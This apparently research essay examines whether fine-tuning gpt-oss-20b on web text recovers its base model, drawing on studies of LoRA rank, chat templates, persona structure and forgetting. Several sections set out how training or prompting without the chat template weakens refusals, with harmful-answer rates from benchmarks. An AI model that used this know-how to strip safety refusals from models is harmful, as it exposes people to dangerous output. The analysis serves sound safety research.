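*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) identifies three arguments that supporters of the hypothesis make. Some emphasize how little data is needed to align a model, some how few parameters have to change, and some that a suitable prompt can align it without changing any. The paper also objects that the original hypothesis does not define "knowledge" and "capabilities" precisely, and says critics have used this vagueness to challenge it. The argument about parameters matters most for an adapter, and neither LIMA's small dataset nor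 Lin and colleagues' prompts settle it.

Some evidence supports the view that post-training makes only a small change to the weights. When Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on a broad mixture of instructions and conversations, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality, even at lower ranks. So a low-rank change can produce a chat model. But companies that can afford it often train all the weights, which doesn't restrict the change to low rank.

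Singular value decomposition is the standard way to examine such a change. It writes Δ as a sum of rank-one pieces,

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which each piece reads one input direction v and writes to one output direction u, with a strength σ called a singular value. The pieces run from strongest to weakest. The best possible approximation of rank r keeps the first r pieces, and it captures a share

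(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

of the whole.

Biderman and colleagues trained all of Llama-2-7B's weights on Python code, then counted how many rank-one components it took to capture 90% of the change. Even at their first checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, the number was 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. It grew with further training and was higher in the feed-forward matrices than in attention. Ten to 100 times Morris's stated rank of 16 is 160 to 1,600. If a change consisted of 1,000 equally strong components, a rank-16 adapter could cancel at most 1.6% of it.

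That experiment continued pretraining on code, and Biderman and colleagues say that instruction tuning might produce changes of lower rank. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, looked at post-training itself. Their main examples were Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its instruction-tuned version and a reasoning model that another developer, DeepSeek, had built from it. With the base matrix written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the output and input directions and Σ holds the singular values, they found that post-training approximately gives

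W_post ≈ (UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ

Here α is a single number that scales all the main singular values, and Q is a rotation that acts the same way on the input and output directions. They found this pattern in attention and feed-forward matrices throughout the network.

A low-rank adapter could not undo even the scaling. Multiplying W by α changes it by (α − 1)W, which has the same rank as W, so no small adapter can subtract the change even though a single number describes it. High rank therefore doesn't show that post-training did something complicated, but it rules out the simplest version of Morris's argument, in which the adapter works by adding −Δ.

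He and Cao also removed the rotation from one side of every attention matrix in the instruction-tuned model, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 85.1% to zero. When they put back a rotation calculated from the other side, accuracy recovered to 84.5%. They conclude that the rotation encodes what the model learned in post-training. The test supports only the narrower claim that the two sides have to match, which one would expect of any working network. Even a small change to a matrix can also rotate directions whose singular values are close together, and it rotates both sides in nearly the same way. The pattern is therefore better evidence that post-training changes are widespread than that they are large or meaningful.

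Morris's adapter left most of gpt-oss-20b's weights unchanged. According to the model card on Hugging Face, he adapted the experts in only three layers. The experts in the other 21 layers, which make up about 80% of the model, are as OpenAI released them, even if he also adapted attention without reporting it. If OpenAI's post-training changed those experts, as He and Cao's results suggest, the changes are still there.

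### Another route to the same behaviour

A model's weights affect its behaviour only through the outputs they produce, and an adapter needs to correct those outputs only for inputs that occur in the text of interest.

Suppose that a layer's inputs on web pages all lie in a space of r dimensions, and let P be the projection onto that space. The adapter −ΔP has rank r at most. On any web-page input x, Px equals x, so the adapted layer computes

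(W + Δ − ΔP)x = Wx

which is exactly the base model's output, however high the rank of Δ.

For example, suppose a base model's layer passes on its two inputs unchanged, and post-training makes both outputs 10% larger. This change to the weights has rank two. If the second input is always zero on web pages, a rank-one adapter that shrinks only the first output can fully restore the layer's original behaviour there. On other text, where the second input isn't zero, the second output remains 10% too large.

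Real inputs span more than 16 dimensions, so the cancellation would only be partial. But an adapter may not need to cancel much. If a few directions in the network determine whether it writes as an assistant, changing those could be enough. A late layer can also offset changes that post-training made in earlier ones. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning tends to produce high-rank changes, but they note that this doesn't rule out low-rank solutions.

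So a small adapter could make gpt-oss-20b behave much like its base model on web text while leaving most of the post-training in its weights. The post-trained behaviour might well return on text unlike the adapter's training data, as it did in Morris's model under the chat template. However, the argument shows only that such an adapter is possible. It doesn't show whether Morris found one, since he trained his to predict FineWeb and had no base model to match.

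### Whether reasoning is also a thin layer

The thin-layer view may hold for some behaviours and fail for others. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tries to isolate the superficial part of alignment, adds only that part to a base model and compares the result with the fully aligned model on mathematics, safety, toxicity and truthfulness. The superficial part accounts for much of the improvement, especially in safety and toxicity, but not all of it.

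Reasoning is the hardest case for this view. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that LIMA and its successors mostly tested conversation, where a change of style alone can greatly improve answers, and left it unclear how post-training affects reasoning. This matters a great deal for gpt-oss because its post-training combined a supervised stage with "a high-compute RL stage" (reinforcement learning), according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*. LIMA's fine-tuning on a thousand well-styled answers is weak evidence about the effects of that kind of training.

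Training that takes a lot of compute can still produce a simple change. Ward, Riechers and Shai trained a rank-one adapter on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct and reached 73–90% of the performance that training all the parameters gives on reasoning benchmarks. They conclude that small changes can bring out most of the new abilities of reasoning models. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct was already a chat model, so the result concerns only the step from chat to reasoning. The missing 10–27% might also reflect skills that are harder to learn.

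He and Cao found the same scaling and rotation after reinforcement learning as after supervised training, which suggests that training for reasoning doesn't change the weights in a wholly different way. In reasoning models, however, the scaling was noticeably stronger in the matrix that produces attention's output. They suggest that this stronger scaling makes the model less likely to stop writing when it is unsure, and so lengthens its chain of thought. If they are right, part of what looks like better reasoning is a greater tendency to keep writing, which is closer to a style than to a skill. That fits gpt-oss-20b's AIME scores, which rise steeply with reasoning effort although the weights stay the same.

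A fine-tune can stop a model from reasoning aloud just by making an ordinary continuation more likely than the opening of a chain of thought. Removing what the model learned from reasoning is much harder. If reinforcement learning also taught gpt-oss problem-solving skills that its base model lacked, training on web pages would do little to remove them. The fine-tuned model could then write like a base model but keep those skills.

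## The view that the assistant stays and only the default format changes

If training on web pages leaves a model's post-trained skills in place, it may also leave the assistant in place. A commenter on Hacker News made this argument within days of Morris's release. In this view, post-training teaches the model the assistant character and how it tends to respond. It also creates a strong expectation that any input is part of a chat between a user and the assistant. Morris's fine-tune seemed to remove the expectation but not the character, so text that looks like a chat would still bring the assistant back.

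On the two-part account, the fine-tune would work even if post-training had changed a great deal, because it leaves most of those changes in place. The thin-layer view, by contrast, holds that post-training is easy to undo because it changed so little.

### A toy model with two kinds of text

A simple illustration makes the argument precise. Suppose that a chat model is a mixture of two predictors, one for chats and one for web text. It gives the next token x the probability

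p(x) = c · p_chat(x) + (1 − c) · p_web(x)

where c is the probability, given the text so far, that the text is a chat. By Bayes' rule, the odds of "chat" after reading an input are

odds = default odds × p_chat(input) / p_web(input)

The default odds apply before the model has read anything. Suppose they are 99:1 in favour of "chat" after post-training, and that fine-tuning on web pages reverses them to 1:99. The last factor measures how strongly the input itself favours "chat". With invented values for four inputs, the odds of "chat" are:

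| Input | Favours "chat" by | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of a web page | 1:1,000 | about 1:10 | 1:99,000 |
| Bare question | 1:1 | 99:1 | 1:99 |
| "Human:" and "Assistant:" labels | 100:1 | 9,900:1 | about 1:1 |
| Full chat template | 1,000,000:1 | 99,000,000:1 | about 10,000:1 |

In the toy model, after fine-tuning, the bare question almost always produces web text, the template almost always produces the assistant, and the plain labels produce the assistant about half the time. Morris reported the same pattern, with the chatbot appearing only sometimes after the plain labels. The match isn't strong evidence, because the toy model's numbers are invented and different ones would have changed the rate for the labels. However, a fine-tuned model that behaved like an assistant after a bare question but not under the template would contradict the toy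 model.

Samples drawn without a prompt directly show how often a model produces web text by default. If the odds against web text were 99:1, about 100,000 of the 10 million samples Morris drew from the original gpt-oss-20b would have been web text. He found almost none, so the real odds were probably higher than 99:1.

The toy model also implies that the original model, without any fine-tuning, should continue a long enough excerpt from a web page as web text, since each sentence adds evidence against "chat". Morris's early attempts at prompting failed. His prompts may have been too short or the default too strong, but it's also possible that gpt-oss doesn't work much like a mixture.

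### Why web pages would change only the default

The same toy model shows how training could change the default and spare the assistant. Let π be the default probability of "chat", and r the probability of "chat" after the model has read a whole training document. The slope of the loss on that document, with respect to the logarithm of the default odds, is

π − r

On a web page r is close to 0, so the slope starts at about 0.99 and training quickly moves the default towards "web". As π falls, the slope shrinks and the default moves more slowly. The same calculation multiplies every update to the chat predictor by r, so training on web pages hardly changes that predictor.

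In this model, reversing the odds lowers the total loss on a web page by ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. On a 1,000-token page, that averages only 0.0046 per token, and nearly all of the reduction comes in the opening words, before it is clear from the text that this is a web page. Anyone with the two models could check this by comparing their losses at each position on new FineWeb pages. If the improvement continued deep into long pages, the fine-tune must have changed more than the default.

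A real network uses the same weights for chats and web text, so a change that improves its predictions on web text may also alter the assistant. How much it does so has to be measured.

### What the template brings out

The template can preserve the assistant's behavior only if models associate it closely with what they learned in post-training. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, tested this by prompting the chat model OLMo 2 13B a million times with only the tokens that open a user's turn. They then searched the 939,000 examples from its supervised fine-tuning for the closest match to each text it generated. A separate model scored how similar two texts were in meaning, with a maximum of 1.

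Some of the texts were near copies. One was a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the same sum, answer and working as a training example but different wrong options. In a smaller comparison, the average similarity to the closest training example was 0.892 with the opening of the template and 0.857 with only the start-of-text token. This gap is modest, perhaps because the start token alone already led to a lot of chat-like text, as it did in gpt-oss, or because unrelated texts score fairly high on this measure. Scores for the OLMo base model would help to separate these explanations.

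In a second, more convincing experiment, Barbero and colleagues filtered the extracted texts and fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 of them. That model solved 78.5% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 73.8% for a model trained on the original data. It scored about the same on general knowledge but much lower on following precise instructions (50.3% against 66.2%). Prompting with a few template tokens had therefore extracted enough post-training data to reproduce most of its measured benefits in another model.

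The template had a similar effect after reinforcement learning, which matters for gpt-oss. Barbero and colleagues tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model. When they gave it the opening of its template, it sometimes wrote out a training question word for word, then worked through it and answered correctly.

The template tokens just before the answer seem especially important for refusals. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) finds that many chat models rely heavily on information gathered at those tokens when deciding whether to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that open the assistant's turn partway through an answer. Harmful and harmless text are much easier to tell apart from the network's internal activity at the inserted tokens than at the answer's own tokens. Morris's training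 left out the template, so it never directly adjusted what the network does at the template tokens.

None of these studies fine-tuned a model on web text. They show that the chat template strongly elicits post-trained behavior, but not that it would still do so after a fine-tune like Morris's.

### Fine-tuning in one format and testing in another

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, tested whether damage to refusals carries over from one format to another. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K in plain text, without the chat template's special tokens. They gave it 400 harmful requests, had GPT-4 rate the answers for harm on a five-point scale, and counted only those with the top rating.

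After the fine-tune, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 11.75% to 40.08% in plain text, from 2.75% to 7.83% under the chat template, and from 0% to 0.42% with a safety prompt added to the template. The model therefore kept most of its refusals under the template, as the two-part account would suggest. But the share grew by a similar factor in both formats, 3.4 in plain text and 2.8 under the template, and much of the template's advantage existed before the fine-tune.

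Other results from the same experiments fit the two-part account less well. When Lyu and colleagues used the chat template for the GSM8K training instead, harmful answers in plain text still rose to 34.08%. Refusals in plain text may be fragile whatever format the training uses. Training in a second plain-text layout raised harmful answers to 57.50% in that layout but only to 17.17% in the first one. So the model's behaviour depends on the particular layout, and dividing formats into chat and web text is too coarse.

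The mathematics training also carried over between formats. After fine-tuning in plain text, the model's GSM8K score under the chat template rose from 20.32% to 31.94%, close to the 33.39% it reached when trained with the template. So a fine-tune without the template can change what the assistant does, at least for improvements in mathematics.

The chat template preserves refusals only if the fine-tuning doesn't use it. Lyu and colleagues also trained the model with the template on OpenOrca, a collection of general instructions and answers, and the share of harmful answers under the template rose from 2.75% to 36.25%.

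Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, used a setup closer to Morris's. They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on harmless instructions and answers, with and without the chat template. Their method was distillation, in which a small model learns partly from the correct answers and partly by matching a larger model's probabilities. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after training without the template, on two tests:

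| Model | Test | With the template | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.72 → 27.36 | 35.15 → 50.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.04 → 19.18 | 19.92 → 40.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.29 → 34.93 | 44.92 → 57.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.18 → 29.81 | 35.44 → 33.31 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.56 → 14.25 | 17.75 → 34.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.69 → 17.81 | 33.94 → 38.44 |

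In five of the six comparisons, refusals weakened mainly without the template. The exception was Llama on HarmBench, where refusals weakened only under the template. This seems to be due to the distillation. With ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, which is closer to what Morris did, Llama's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench under the template barely moved, from 12.18% to 12.19%. But Gemma's rate under the template rose from 11.56% to 20.37% on HarmBench and from 16.04% to 28.71% on SORRY-Bench. Training without the template therefore usually preserves refusals under it, but not in every model.

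Budathoki and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity before and after training. They subtracted the average activity on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, then measured how similar the resulting direction was before and after. On a scale where 1 means no change, the similarity was 0.97 to 0.99 after training without the template and 0.53 to 0.75 after training with it. This supports the idea that training outside the template leaves much of the refusal mechanism unchanged. However, the distilled Llama kept a similarity of 0.97 while its harmful answers on HarmBench more than doubled, so a model can keep this direction and still refuse less.

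When Budathoki and colleagues gave the models the harmful request with no formatting, the distilled Gemma's HarmBench figure rose only from 14.50% to 16.06%, and Llama's and Qwen's fell. Gemma's figure had nearly doubled when they removed the template but used an instruction layout. So the damage depended on the layout, as it did in the Llama 2 experiments.

Both studies trained models to answer requests, which may weaken refusals in a way that training on web pages doesn't. They are good evidence that a fine-tune's effects can depend on the format, but they don't measure the effects of Morris's fine-tune.

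### One character among many

The idea that the assistant is a character is years old, and two works from 2026 develop it in detail. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. As evidence, they describe sending Claude Opus 4.6, without any chat formatting, a request for a poem about cats. The model treated the request as part of a programming notebook and completed the file's metadata instead of writing a poem.

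Opus 4.6 could still continue documents, and it did so when the chat format was left out. gpt-oss-20b behaved differently in Morris's unprompted samples, so the tendency to produce a chat must be much stronger in some models than in others. Removing that tendency from gpt-oss-20b might give it a default that Opus 4.6 already has.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant character in the internal activity of three chat models. They had each model play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and recorded its average activity in each. The roles differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters to roles like reviewer and consultant, and the models' default assistant was near the consultant end. In Gemma 2 27B, whose base model is public, the main directions along which roles differed were nearly the same in the base model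 as in the chat model.

Lu and colleagues found that chat models were more likely to take on other identities when their activations were pushed away from the assistant end of a persona axis. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant's region. If so, a small fine-tune could plausibly change a model's default without destroying the assistant.

One of Morris's examples on the Hugging Face model card is consistent with this view. After introducing itself as Tiffani, the fine-tuned model also wrote the other speaker's next question and Tiffani's reply. It treated the text as a conversation, but with Tiffani in place of ChatGPT.

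But Lu and colleagues also found that emotional conversations, and ones that pushed the model to reflect on itself, could draw it away from the assistant within an ordinary chat. Marks and colleagues report that when a user's message to Claude Opus 4.5 was only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, a common placeholder in programs, the model replied with the rest of a Python script. So although the template is strong evidence of a chat, the content of a message can outweigh it.

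### Traces of the assistant in ordinary text

Marks and colleagues also report evidence against a strict version of the two-part account, in which post-training changes only the assistant and the default. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, with no chat formatting. The model always changed the subject immediately, so it avoided the harmful content even when it was continuing a document rather than answering a user.

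In another test, they wrote an unfinished user message that proposed two tasks and left the choice to a coin flip. One task was a probability question, which the model tends to like, and the other was to help poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result of the flip. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the result that selected the harmless task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. The assistant's preferences therefore affected the model's predictions of the user's words. One explanation they offer is "persona leakage", in which post-training makes the assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes.

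In the toy model's terms, post-training also changed the web predictor. A fine-tune that changed only the default odds would leave those changes in place, producing a document-writer with some of the assistant's inhibitions. Training on FineWeb might also remove those inhibitions, but probably only where ordinary web pages would trigger them, and few pages in a filtered crawl contain instructions for making weapons.

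### How to test it on a fine-tuned model

If fine-tuning changed only the default format, the fine-tuned model should refuse harmful requests under the chat template about as often as the original chat model. In raw text, it should refuse about as rarely as the original base model, which may still refuse sometimes. With plain "Human:" and "Assistant:" labels, its refusal rate should fall in between. Under the chat template, it should also keep other post-trained behaviour, including step-by-step reasoning.

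A large drop in refusals under the chat template would refute this view, provided the test used the same requests and template for both models. The view would also be refuted if the fine-tuned model still refused much more often than the base model in raw text, because the view attributes refusals to the assistant character, which no longer appears there by default. A small rise in harmful answers under the template would count only against the strict version of the view.

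The strict version of this view looks doubtful for gpt-oss-20b, because VentureBeat reported a loss of quality under the chat template. The existing evidence favours a weaker version, in which the fine-tune mostly changes the default format but also somewhat damages the assistant.

### Leaving the template out

Even if the assistant is intact, a change of default can matter a great deal for safety. The chat template is not part of the weights, so anyone who downloads an open model can leave it out. Someone looking for harmful text would use whatever format works best, so a high refusal rate under the template offers little protection.

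One objection, which is partly right, is that people could do the same with the original model. In Budathoki and colleagues' tests, leaving out the chat template raised the HarmBench figure for the original Llama 3.2 3B from 12.18% to 35.44% without any fine-tuning. For Llama-2-7B-chat, Lyu and colleagues found a rise from 2.75% to 11.75%, and fine-tuning then took it to 40.08%. Fine-tuning may add more with gpt-oss, because the original model defaults so strongly to chat that leaving out the template doesn't reliably remove the assistant.

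When a company instead runs the model and lets users reach it only through a chat program, the company's software adds the template to every message, and users can't normally remove it. If the two-part account is right, a model like Morris's would then still refuse most of what the original model refused.

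## The view that the result is a new web-text model, not the old base model

On a third view, Morris turned a chat model into a new web-text model and recovered nothing of OpenAI's original base model. He trained gpt-oss-20b to predict FineWeb pages, and a model that does this well will write like FineWeb whether or not it resembles the base model. The two views discussed so far disagree about how much of the assistant remains, but both assume that the web-like text comes from the base model, and that assumption may be wrong.

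Recovery and imitation are easy to confuse because a base model and FineWeb have something in common: neither consists mostly of chats. Suppose that a model's unprompted samples fall into three kinds, in these invented proportions:

| Kind of text | Chat model | Base model | Perfect imitator of FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 98% | 2% | 2% |
| Science and code | 1% | 49% | 5% |
| Ordinary web pages | 1% | 49% | 93% |

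The KL divergence from the base model is 3.74 for the chat model and 0.80 for the imitator. This is a 78% reduction, although the training used no information about the base model. But the imitator writes science and code only about a tenth as often as the base model.

OpenAI's pretraining data leaned toward science and code. VentureBeat also reports that critics suspected heavy use of synthetic data, which is text written by other models. If OpenAI used such text in pretraining, the true base model would sometimes write like that too, and training on FineWeb would push the model away from it. Morris clarified that he had recovered the distribution, not the weights, but this doesn't answer the objection, which is that he did not recover the distribution.

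### One corpus, two objectives

An experiment by Marek and colleagues shows how much the training objective matters when the original pretraining data is missing. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The model got better at Verilog but forgot other things, measured as a drop in average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge.

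To reduce the forgetting, they added a second term to the loss:

total loss = Verilog loss + λ × replay loss

The replay loss is computed on text that stands in for the model's earlier training data, and λ sets its weight. Marek and colleagues didn't have Meta's private pretraining data, so they used text the Llama model generated without a prompt and pretraining data from OLMo 3, another developer's open model. For the replay loss, they tried both the ordinary next-token loss and the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the current model's at each position in the replay text.

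The KL version almost eliminated forgetting with both substitutes. The next-token version on OLMo data caused more forgetting than training on Verilog with no replay. Both versions used the same text, so the difference came from the objective.

To see why, take one position in an OLMo document and one possible next token. Let q be the current model's probability for that token, p the original model's, and d the token's actual frequency in the corpus after that context. The network gives each token a score, which it then converts into a probability. On average, the slopes of the two losses with respect to that score are

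next-token loss: q − d

KL loss: q − p

Training lowers q when the slope is positive and raises it when the slope is negative. At the start q equals p, so the KL slope is zero and the penalty has no effect until the Verilog training changes the model's predictions, when it starts to pull them back. The next-token slope is zero only if the model already matches the corpus. If a word follows 10% of the time in OLMo's data and Llama assigns it 4%, next-token training pushes the probability towards 10%, while the KL penalty holds it at 4%. Marek and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the next-token loss forces the model to learn an entirely new distribution.

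Morris used only a next-token loss on a substitute corpus, so he trained the model toward d, FineWeb's own frequencies. To train it toward the base model, he would have needed the base model's predictions as p. The only original model he had was the chat model, and holding its predictions fixed would have prevented the change he wanted.

The Llama result doesn't show how far a FineWeb fine-tune would end up from the base model. Marek and colleagues measured knowledge, not style or refusals, and they were also training their model on Verilog. But a model gets most of that knowledge from pretraining, so losing it probably moves a chat model away from its base as well.

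Morris's run may also have caused less forgetting. In experiments on much smaller models, Marek and colleagues found that low learning rates reduce forgetting, and Morris used a very low one. They also found that models forget more when they have little spare capacity, for example after training on 17,000 tokens per parameter. Even if OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b on ten trillion tokens, that would be only about 480 per parameter, so the model could probably learn some of FineWeb's patterns without overwriting much.

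### Low rank doesn't prevent forgetting

Supporters of recovery might answer that a low-rank adapter can't learn much new. Biderman and colleagues did find that LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues also found that it learned less, but in their experiment it forgot more. They pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical web text. LoRA improved the model's mathematics less than full fine-tuning did and did more damage to its predictions on FineWeb-Edu.

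The study used the same small learning rate for every method. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, which could explain why it learned less, but doesn't so easily explain why it forgot more. The result comes from single runs of a small model and doesn't overturn the earlier finding on Llama-2-7B. But it does mean that low rank alone doesn't guarantee that a fine-tune leaves the rest of a model's behaviour intact.

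Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a case closer to Morris's, because it trains a chat model on plain documents. After training on the company's internal documents, Qwen3-8B answered 43% of questions about them correctly, up from 18%. Its score on IF-eval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 85% to 45%. With LoRA, the model learned less from the documents and still lost post-trained behaviour.

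So training on documents can teach a model new content, not just release what was already there. But Thinking Machines' documents were full of facts that were new to Qwen3-8B, while FineWeb pages are much more like the text gpt-oss-20b was already trained on. The drop on IF-eval isn't evidence of recovery, because the comparison doesn't include the score of Qwen3-8B's base model, and a damaged assistant can fail to follow instructions without becoming more like its base.

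### Training on another model's text

Morris also reported that the tuned model no longer wrote a chain of thought. But many kinds of training can weaken reasoning without bringing a model closer to its base.

In 2026, researchers used LoRA to train several chat models on other models' answers to everyday requests, then gave each model 200 problems from each of four tests. The models mostly kept their scores on following instructions and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but some did much worse on competition mathematics, especially on harder problems. MMLU needs only a one-token answer, while the mathematics generally needs long chains of reasoning. Training on a stronger model's answers could also lower scores, so the models weren't simply copying a weaker one.

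The researchers tentatively concluded that the models had picked up an unfamiliar style of reasoning and used it badly. Their best evidence was that a little training on a model's own earlier answers on unrelated subjects usually restored its original performance.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, held the content of the training data fixed and changed only who wrote it. They took answers by GPT-4.1 and had either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrite them. Training on the student's own rewrites preserved more of its accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Rewrites by Sonnet 5 also lowered accuracy, but rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the student, did about as little harm as the student's own. How close the text was to what the student would have written seemed to matter more than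 how capable the writer was.

Like another model's answers, FineWeb is text that gpt-oss-20b didn't write, but it contains few worked answers to users' requests and none in OpenAI's chat format. It therefore gives the model little opportunity to learn a new way of reasoning in that format. Two of the 2026 experiments on training with other models' answers suggest that this would make the damage milder. Training on lists of numbers from another model did much less harm than training on its prose. Models trained on another model's answers with their own reasoning mode switched off were also damaged less once it was switched back on.

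Training on web pages could still reduce reasoning simply because the pages contain no reasoning traces. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a reasoning model on data without chains of thought cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and sharply shortened its responses. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) finds that fine-tuning can improve a model's answers in a subject while suppressing its ability to produce valid reasoning traces. These experiments used questions and answers, so web pages may have a weaker effect within the chat template. On bare text, though, one would expect a model to omit its chain of thought after training on almost any documents that lack one.

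### What 20,000 web pages couldn't teach

Imitation alone can't explain everything the tuned model wrote. It almost certainly learned its verbatim book passages during OpenAI's training, and the fine-tune probably made them easier to elicit. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found the same pattern in a large Llama model, whose recall of books fell sharply after post-training and largely returned after fine-tuning on other text.

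The training set was also too small to account for the tuned model's fluency and knowledge, nearly all of which must come from OpenAI's training. Marek and colleagues cite 7 to 20 tokens per parameter as the range that makes the best use of computing power in pretraining. By that standard, even the upper estimate for Morris's run, 197 million tokens, would suit a new network of only about 10 to 28 million parameters, which couldn't write anything like the tuned model's continuations.

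This is a good reply to the claim that Morris recovered nothing, but a weaker one to the claim that he didn't recover the base model's distribution. That distribution includes how often the model writes each kind of text, as well as what it can write. A model could recite a novel when given the opening lines and still cover subjects in FineWeb's proportions when it generates text without a prompt. Most likely, the fine-tuned model has the old content and skills but differs from the base model in how often it writes each kind of text. Researchers can test how large that difference is, at least in other model families.

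### How base models predict people

Such a test needs a property that distinguishes base models from chat models and that training on web pages wouldn't directly produce. One promising property is how well a model predicts what people do in psychology experiments, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) studied in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. Each transcript records one person's whole session, including the instructions and every choice. In one experiment, people saw words such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for real words and another for invented ones.

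Binz and colleagues gave models these transcripts and measured each model's loss on the person's responses alone. For each experiment they expressed the gap as

d = (post-trained model's loss − base model's loss) / standard deviation

so a positive d means that the base model predicts people better. The average d was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. These are small effects, but the base model won almost every direct comparison across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families.

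In instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, so newer models are better subjects for a recovery test. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Overconfidence doesn't fully explain the gap, because post-trained models also picked people's actual choices less accurately. Chat templates made their predictions even worse, so a fair test would use the same plain format for every model.

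A fine-tuned model could also improve on this measure without recovering its base model's behavior. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of psychology experiments. It predicted people better even on new tasks, with an average d of 0.28, larger than the usual gap between base and chat models. People wrote most of FineWeb, so training on it might also make any model's predictions somewhat more human-like, even though it isn't a collection of psychology experiments.

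Testing a property on which chat models sometimes do better than base models would help with this problem. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 pairs of base and chat models predicted people's decisions in bargaining and other games. When the games lasted several rounds, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. When both models received identical plain prompts, the base model was still better about five times as often as the chat model. But the chat model was better about four times as often in single-round games, and about twice as often in choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training pushes predictions towards what people ought to do, which works well for simple choices but misses grudges and favours that build up over several rounds.

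A model that had recovered its base distribution should therefore predict long games better and single-round games worse. A model that was damaged overall would predict both worse, and one that had become more human-like overall would predict both better.

The lottery result seems to conflict with Binz and colleagues, who found that base models did better in every domain, including risky choices. The prompts may explain the difference, since Binz and colleagues' transcripts include a participant's earlier choices, while Shapira and colleagues presented each lottery on its own. Chat models also did better in the first round of the long games, before there was any history to use.

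A third property is output variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces its loss through 13 models, mostly stages of OLMo 3's post-training, and locates the loss in the weights rather than in the chain-of-thought format. Variety is less useful here because FineWeb is itself extremely varied, and a model trained on it could produce more varied output by imitating it.

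### Telling recovery from imitation

The simplest test would be to repeat Morris's fine-tune on a chat model whose base model is public, then measure what share of the gap between the two models the fine-tune closes. This should be measured both on new FineWeb pages and on text unlike FineWeb, such as psychology transcripts or records of long games, because a recovered base model and a good imitator of web text would both predict FineWeb pages well.

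Suppose the average loss on people's responses is 1.70 for the chat model and 1.60 for the base model. If the tuned model scores 1.62, it has closed 80% of the gap on text it never trained on, which would favour recovery. If it scores 1.69, it has closed only 10%, and a large improvement on FineWeb would suggest imitation.

Because of Centaur, researchers would need to check a good score in two further ways. They could give the base model the same FineWeb training, which would show how much that training changes the score when there is no post-training to reverse. They could also compare individual predictions, since two models can have the same average loss and be wrong about different people.

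Using two model families would make the test stronger. Researchers could choose families whose base models had clearly different pretraining data, one heavy in code and the other in general web pages, and train both chat models on the same FineWeb documents. If the training recovers base models, each tuned model should move towards its own base, and the two should differ in the ways their bases do. If it teaches the models to imitate FineWeb text, they should become more like each other, even where their bases differ.

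The test also needs an example of real recovery for comparison. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, copied pretrained weights back into selected layers of chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The resulting hybrids wrote more varied text with little loss of quality. Because they contain layers from the base model, a measure of recovery that detected no movement towards the base in them would be too insensitive to use on a FineWeb fine-tune.

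Even without OpenAI's base model, anyone could run the original gpt-oss-20b and Morris's version on the same games in the same plain format. If Morris's version predicted better in long games but worse in single-round games, the result would be hard to explain as damage. It would also be the first evidence of recovery on text that looks nothing like FineWeb.

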